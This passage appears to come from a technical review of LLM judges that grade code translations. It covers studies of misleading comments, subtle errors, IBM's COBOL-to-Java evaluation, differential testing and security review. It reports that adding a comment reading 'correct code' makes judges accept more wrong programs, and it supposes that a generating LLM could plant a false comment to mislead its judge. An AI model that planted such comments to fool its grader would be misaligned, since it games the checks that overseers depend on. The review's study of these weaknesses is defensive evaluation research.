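Of the 17 faulty labels, four were on pairs labeled "equivalent" in which the model had found a real difference that the tests missed. The other 13 came from problems with more than one acceptable answer. For example, if a problem asks for any shortest route between two towns, two programs may print different routes and both pass, even though they aren't functionally equivalent. In translation, the source program determines which route to print. An independently written reference might print a different one, and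 a judge that compared T only with R would then reject a faithful translation.

The faulty labels may also have inflated the count of 24 shared failures, because the study recorded a mislabelled pair as a shared failure if all three models judged it correctly.

### Misleading names and comments

Superficial features other than resemblance can also influence a judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that had a task description and a single program, but no reference. Judges without a reference get the same inputs in code generation, but the programs in this study were written by people, for beginners' contests. The judges date from 2023 to early 2025.

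The researchers collected 200 problems for each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. They removed all comments and recorded the judges' verdicts. Then they made changes that don't affect what the program does and asked again. These are two judges' accuracies in percent on the Python programs:

| Change to the program | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
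|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 80.7 |
| Added the comment "correct code" | 92.2 | 51.0 | 82.8 | 65.3 |
| Renamed variables to 24 random letters | 87.3 | 55.4 | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Added a comment that a beginner wrote it | 79.6 | 71.0 | 53.2 | 86.8 |
| Added comments describing the wrong task | 60.5 | 82.5 | 48.7 | 85.5 |

Two words in a comment raised the share of wrong programs that GPT-4o accepted from 37% to 49%, and the share that Claude accepted from 19% to 35%. Comments that described the wrong task instead caused many false rejections.

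Most of these changes made the judges more lenient or stricter without making them much worse at telling right from wrong. If we average the two columns for each judge, the comment "correct code" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.9% to 71.6% but raised Claude's from 72.5% to 74.1%. Claude had been rejecting too many correct programs, and the comment, though uninformative, helped by making it more lenient. Here too, accuracy on balanced data hides extra false acceptances.

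Surprisingly, replacing names with meaningless ones mostly made the judges more lenient. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, random single-letter names made it stricter, but names of two or more letters made it increasingly lenient as they got longer. Adding functions that the program never calls also had a stronger effect as their number grew. With eight of them, Gemini accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs, up from 37%. Moon and colleagues point out that these changes also make the code longer, so length itself may be part of the cause.

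Telling Gemini to write test cases before judging reduced some of the effects but removed none, and Gemini's accuracy on the unchanged programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

Newer judges still have this problem. The 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench* reports that all the models it tested are sensitive to variable names and misleading comments when they choose between two answers to a coding task. The order of the answers also affects the choice.

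The simplest defence is to delete all comments before judging, but comments can also help the judge. The 2025 version of *CodeJudgeBench* found that judges did better with the whole answer, including its comments and explanation, than with the code alone. Deleting comments should do less harm in translation, where the source program already shows what the code is meant to do. It would also prevent false comments from misleading the judge. For example, an LLM that produces candidate A could add "same rounding as the C version" above the faulty line, and a judge might believe it.

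Moon and colleagues leave open whether a reference would make these effects weaker or stronger. A correct program beside the candidate could draw the judge's attention back to the code. But the reference's own names and comments also give the judge more surface features to compare.

### Very small errors

On HumanEval-X, larger judges without a reference graded model-written programs well but failed to tell correct solutions from copies with a minimal mutation, such as a changed operator. The probability that a language model assigns to the code was a weaker guide to generated programs, but it consistently separated the original solutions from the mutated ones. The original solutions are public, however, so a model may assign them a high probability partly because they were in its training data.

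In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) also found that general accuracy and sensitivity to small errors are different things. Their programs came from contestants who were allowed to use AI, and the problems were new, so the judges can't have seen the solutions. Four judges received the problem statement and a program but no reference solution. The researchers compared the judges' scores with the contest results by ROC-AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen accepted program higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. They also inserted single defects into accepted programs and checked whether these changed the scores more than harmless edits did.

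Claude scored 0.70 and Gemini 0.77 on the contest results, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude was clearly better on the inserted defects, scoring 0.84 to Gemini's 0.75. A team that picked its judge by general accuracy might therefore have picked the one that misses more small errors. The score on inserted defects is probably more relevant, because translations tend to fail in small ways as translators improve.

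Small errors are much easier to find if the judge has the original program beside the altered one. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applies one to five automatic edits to each of 418 short Python programs. Some edits are harmless, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Others change the program's behaviour, such as swapping `+` with `-` or `and` with `or`. The judge sees both versions and decides whether they are equivalent.

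Two open models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, were right on 99.69% and 98.16% of the pairs. When Qwen3 had to answer without reasoning first, it scored 88% overall and only 79% on pairs with five edits. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, labelled almost all pairs non-equivalent, so it was right on 99% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 12% of the equivalent ones. Removing the example in its prompt, which had the answer "no", raised its accuracy on equivalent pairs to 31%.

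The contrast with HumanEval-X suggests that a correct program in the same language can make tiny errors easy to spot. This is the best argument for a reference in any of these studies, but the benefit depends on the two programs being near copies. A human-written reference may use a different approach, and then the judge gets the kind of pair on which o4-mini scored 80 to 90%. Apart from its language, the source program may be closer to the candidate than the reference is. SCRBench's errors are also fairly easy to notice, since several of the edits change every matching operator in the program, and none replaces `/` with `//`.

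A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. Mistral Small judged 94.71% of the pairs correctly, but when Saghatchian and colleagues asked which edit had changed the behaviour, it named the right one only 54.44% of the time, compared with 97.07% for GPT-OSS-120B. If a judge rejects candidate A for the wrong reason, a developer repairing the translation could fix the addition instead of the rounding.

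## Grading COBOL-to-Java translation at IBM without a reference

The judges in PolyHuman compared short contest programs, whereas IBM has to grade translated business code for a commercial product, watsonx Code Assistant for Z, which converts mainframe programs from COBOL to Java. Its developers decided against using references and explain in *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* what they use instead. Most of the evidence below is about translated code, but two of IBM's studies are about explaining and generating COBOL. All the judges ran on models from 2025 or earlier. IBM is describing its own product and gives no figures for several of its claims.

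### One paragraph in, one method out

COBOL programs are divided into named blocks called paragraphs. The product first analyses the whole program and proposes a set of Java classes, whose methods have headers but no code yet. A developer can revise this design. An LLM then translates one paragraph at a time, each into one Java method. It receives the paragraph, the header of the method to write, and a map of which Java variables and methods replace the COBOL ones.

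IBM's running example adds a customer record to a file through CICS, the software that handles transactions on IBM mainframes. In COBOL, CICS stores a status code after trying to write the record, and the program has to check it. In Java, a failed write throws an exception. Much simplified, the two versions look like this:

```cobol
EXEC CICS WRITE ... RESP(STATUS-CODE) END-EXEC
IF STATUS-CODE NOT = DFHRESP(NORMAL)
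    PERFORM REPORT-ERROR
END-IF
```

```java
try {
    file.write(...);
} catch (CicsConditionException e) {
    reportError();
}
```

The Java version has no `if` and no visible status check, and the full method needs several lines of set-up that are implicit in the COBOL statement. A correct translation can therefore look very different from its source. Another correct translation might copy the status code into a variable and test it, as the COBOL does.

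### Why IBM doesn't use references

IBM gives two reasons for grading without a reference. Experts would have to write the references and rewrite them whenever the class design changed, because the same COBOL paragraph might then need a different method header and different variables. A paragraph can also have several correct translations, so comparing a candidate with a reference may require proving that two Java methods are equivalent.

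The first reason is stronger. The second applies at least as much to comparing Java with COBOL, which IBM does instead. It also doesn't rule out showing an LLM judge a reference as a worked example, and IBM reports no experiment that tried this.

IBM also argues that none of the alternatives is good enough alone:

- Formal proof is impossible in general, and the tools that manage it in special cases can't bridge the gap between COBOL and Java.
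- Execution requires a suitably configured mainframe and a complete program, but the LLM translates one method at a time. Building a test environment for every method would take too much work. Testing whole programs often fails too: if each of ten paragraphs has a 90% chance of a correct translation, and the errors are independent, the whole program has only about a 35% chance of being correct. A failure also doesn't show which paragraph is at fault.
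- Expert review is too slow for large, frequent tests, especially as COBOL experts are scarce.
- LLM judges make more mistakes than experts and often know too little about CICS.

The objection to execution partly reflects the state of the product in July 2025. IBM had built a system for compiling and running translations on mainframes, but the translator wasn't yet good enough to make testing whole programs worthwhile.

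### Program checks and an LLM judge

IBM combines program checks, which are reliable but cover only some kinds of error, with an LLM judge, which can look for any error but is less reliable. The simplest checks look for empty output, endlessly repeated text and Java code that doesn't parse. Others compare the Java method with the COBOL paragraph:

- The Java code must read every variable that the COBOL code reads and write every variable that it writes. The checker ignores how often this happens, because comparing the counts caused too many false alarms.
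- Each call to another paragraph must have a matching method call with the right parameters.
- Calls to CICS, databases and similar systems must match one to one. The checker lines up the two lists of calls with an algorithm first developed for comparing proteins, then reports any calls that are missing, invented or have the wrong parameters.

These checks don't cover arithmetic. A Java method that adds two amounts where the COBOL code subtracts them would pass because it uses the same variables. So would a division that rounds the wrong way, like the one in candidate A of the averaging function. The judge has to find such errors.

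The judge reads the COBOL code, the maps and the Java code, then gives a score from 1 to 7 with its reasons. A 7 means that the translation is correct, concise and idiomatic, and a 6 means that it is functionally equivalent but clumsy. Translations that score 5 or lower are incorrect. A developer could fix the errors with minimal effort at 5, moderate effort at 4 and major effort at 3. A 2 means that the translation is beyond repair, and a 1 means that the output is not a real attempt at translation.

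To demonstrate the system, IBM put three faults into the Java version of the customer-record example:

| Fault | Program checks | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an undeclared variable for the customer number | Found | Missed |
| Catches the wrong type of exception | Missed | Found |
| Passes the wrong dump setting when ending the program | Found | Missed |

Together, the checks and the judge found all three faults. But the judge also reported a problem that didn't exist, and it gave the translation a 5 even though the first fault prevents the code from compiling. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it instructs the judge to score "correctness of the control flow", and neither of the faults the judge missed is about control flow.

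One constructed example can't show how often the combination works. IBM reports that the combination greatly reduced the need for expert review but gives no figures. IBM also compares two versions of the translator. One did better on the checks of CICS and database calls, but the judge preferred it on only one of the two benchmarks. The checks and the judge can therefore rank the versions differently, and IBM doesn't establish which ranking was right.

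Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) report further results from code generation in *Beyond Blind Spots*. They used an LLM to write 100 COBOL programs with deliberate errors and had four of IBM's production judges look for problems. On their own, the judges found about 45 to 63% of them. When the prompt included the findings of a rule-based checker, the best judge reached 74.1%.

These percentages are probably too high. Nobody knew the total number of problems, so the researchers counted only those that the checker or the unaided judge had found. Most of the gain also came from problems that the checker had pointed out to the judge. With hints, the judges reported only 45 to 70% of the problems they had found unaided, perhaps because the hints distracted them from other problems. The COBOL-to-Java system avoids that risk by running the checks and the judge separately.

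### Comparing the judge with experts

IBM has two ways of validating its translation judge without references. In the first, experts score a sample of translations and explain their scores, and the developers adjust the prompt so the judge grades more like the experts. IBM doesn't report how closely the judge ended up agreeing with them.

Expert ratings are hard to get. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) studied judges of COBOL explanations. Six models explained each of 25 code snippets, and seven experts rated the explanations. Because each expert rated different snippets, the researchers couldn't measure how well the experts agreed.

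The researchers instead measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a judge's ranking of the six models and their average scores matched the experts'. Two real judges got 0.76 and 0.74, which the researchers describe as high. Random scores got 0.589, and a copy of the experts' ratings with a tenth of the grades changed by one point got 0.866. The real judges were only slightly more than halfway between those two results.

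### Translations in a known order

IBM's second method tests whether the judge can rank translations whose order of quality is already known. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts*, call their version REFINE. For COBOL-to-Java translation, it worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 241 COBOL snippets from the product's test suite.
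2. Three Llama 3 models, with 70 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, translated each snippet into Java. The largest model should usually produce the best translation and the smallest the worst.
3. A still larger model, Llama 3 405B, scored each translation from 0 to 100 twice, once as a translation from COBOL to Java and once in reverse. The researchers kept a snippet only if the average score never rose from a larger translator to a smaller one. That left 174 snippets.
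4. Twelve judges, made from six models with two prompts each, scored the remaining translations from 1 to 7.

A judge's alignment score is the share of pairs in which it scores the supposedly better translation higher. Each snippet has three pairs. If a judge scores the translations 6, 5 and 2, from supposedly best to worst, it gets all three pairs right. With scores of 6, 6 and 2, it gets two right, because ties count as errors. This keeps a judge from doing well by giving every translation the same score.

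Llama 3.2 3B did badly, as expected. DeepSeek-Coder 33B also did badly, which surprised the researchers. Several other judges scored too close together to rank. The paper shows the translation scores only in a chart. It reports that REFINE helped IBM raise alignment scores from below 0.7 to above 0.9 "in some coding tasks", but doesn't specify whether translation was one of them.

An alignment score near 0.7 is not very hard to reach. Random scores from 1 to 7 would get about 0.43. A judge that gave the best of three translations a 7 and the other two a 1 would get 0.67, even if one of those two was nearly correct and the other was hopeless.

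The filter in step 3 causes two further problems. Llama 3 405B was also one of the six judge models, so it had an advantage on examples whose order it had already approved. And because the filter allows ties, some snippets may have two equally bad translations. A good judge would score both of them 1 and lose credit for doing so.

### What a known order leaves open

Even a perfect alignment score doesn't show that a judge can tell correct translations from incorrect ones. Suppose a judge scores three translations of the averaging function and gives 7 to the correct candidate B, 6 to candidate A and 5 to TransCoder's first attempt, which is wrong more often than A. The order is right, but a 6 on IBM's scale means functionally equivalent, so the judge has falsely accepted A. All three Llama translations of a COBOL snippet could also be wrong, and a judge could still score well on REFINE by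 ranking them correctly. To validate a pass mark, IBM would need translations it knows are correct or incorrect.

Known orderings are better suited to IBM's other purpose, finding out whether a new version of the translator improves on the old one. But large differences in quality can make the test too easy. *LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated scores instead of real code. Each virtual translator had 100 true scores between 0 and 30, and ten virtual judges reproduced them with varying amounts of error.

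Even the worst judge, which was unreliable on 80 of the 100 translations, detected an average difference of 2 points between two translators (p = 0.01). But when the difference was only half a point, the best judge's result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). A judge that can distinguish a 70-billion-parameter translator from a 1-billion-parameter one may therefore be unable to distinguish two successive versions of a product.

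REFINE is stricter than this simulated test because it compares individual translations rather than averages. It also allows further rounds with smaller differences between quality levels. For COBOL explanations, Fandina and colleagues reduced the average gaps between levels from 11.8 and 18.4 points out of 100 to 7.3 and 13.0, and the three best judges did worse. They report no second round for translation.

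### Running both programs

Differential testing, which runs the source program and the translation on the same inputs and compares their outputs, needs no judge. One of the CUDA programs in *Kaizen* simulates neurons, which can't fire again for a short time after firing. The program counts down this time at every step, but one translation left out the countdown line. The translation compiled and passed all three of the developers' tests. Kaizen then generated inputs on which the translation failed, including one with a single time step.

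Kaizen also creates variants of each source program through harmless edits, such as adding an unused variable, and has the models translate them. A fine-tuned version of CodeLlama 13B, an older model, translated 393 variants of the neuron program. All the translations compiled, but none was correct on every input.

In practice, though, Kaizen relies partly on references. Its test programs come with their own checks, and the neuron program's check compares the results with a separate CPU version. Kaizen uses such checks when they exist and otherwise compares the outputs of the original program S and its translation T directly. On some inputs to three of the programs, the original CUDA code failed its check while the translation passed. Without the check, a grader that treated S's output as correct would have marked the translation wrong.

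Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, used differential testing to compare a 33,429-line COBOL program at American Express with its Java translation. They overcame one of IBM's objections to execution by running the COBOL code on an ordinary workstation and supplying prepared answers to its database queries and other external calls. With help from AI agents, they created 849 test cases covering 78.1% of the COBOL program's branches. The comparisons exposed 61 defects in the Java code, and after these were fixed, the two programs' results matched in all 849 cases.

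The researchers then inserted 450 new defects into the Java code, one at a time, and the tests caught 47.6% of them. The table shows some of the results for defects in code that the tests executed.

| Inserted defect | Executed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted a call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 |
| Changed a comparison, such as `<` | 43 | 22 |
| Swapped "and" with "or" | 45 | 13 |
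| Changed rounding or precision | 35 | 0 |

The error in candidate A belongs in the last row. The tests missed all the rounding defects because they rarely used values where rounding mattered. Agreement on 849 cases is therefore good evidence that the Java code performs the right steps in the right order, but weak evidence that it calculates every amount correctly.

The comparison can also be too strict. It includes the order in which paragraphs first run, so a correct translation with a very different structure might fail. That could be a problem for IBM, which wants object-oriented Java instead of COBOL in Java syntax.

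### Helping people find security flaws

Some translations pass ordinary tests but are unsafe. In Java, a prepared statement keeps a user's input separate from a database command. Some of the Python translations in *When Code Crosses Borders* instead insert the input into the command as text. Both versions can return the same records for ordinary input, but the Python version lets an attacker add their own commands.

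The study's LLM judge receives the source program, the translation, the type of flaw to look for, the code in the source program that guards against it, and a worked example of the same type. Several models give verdicts, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, settles their disagreements. On 60 translations into Python, the judge found 76.0% of the flaws, and 82.6% of its warnings were right. These figures are consistent with finding 19 of 25 flaws and raising four false alarms. Of the four other tools tested, the one that found the most flaws caught 66.7%, but half its warnings were false.

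The comparison doesn't show how much seeing the source program helped, because the judge also had notes on which flaw to look for and where the source program guarded against it. A team translating old code will rarely have notes this detailed.

Two security researchers review each translation independently, and a third settles any disagreement, with the judge's verdict and reasons as additional evidence. Reviewers may well need this help, since in a separate test, 30 developers looking for flaws in eight translations were right only 49.6% of the time on average. The senior developers reached 67.2% but took more than twice as long as the juniors.

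The source program can also be the wrong standard for security. When the source contained a known vulnerability, the five translators, all from 2024 or early 2025, preserved it in about 65% of cases. A grader that checks only for functional equivalence would not reject a translation for this, but a security reviewer would want to know about it.
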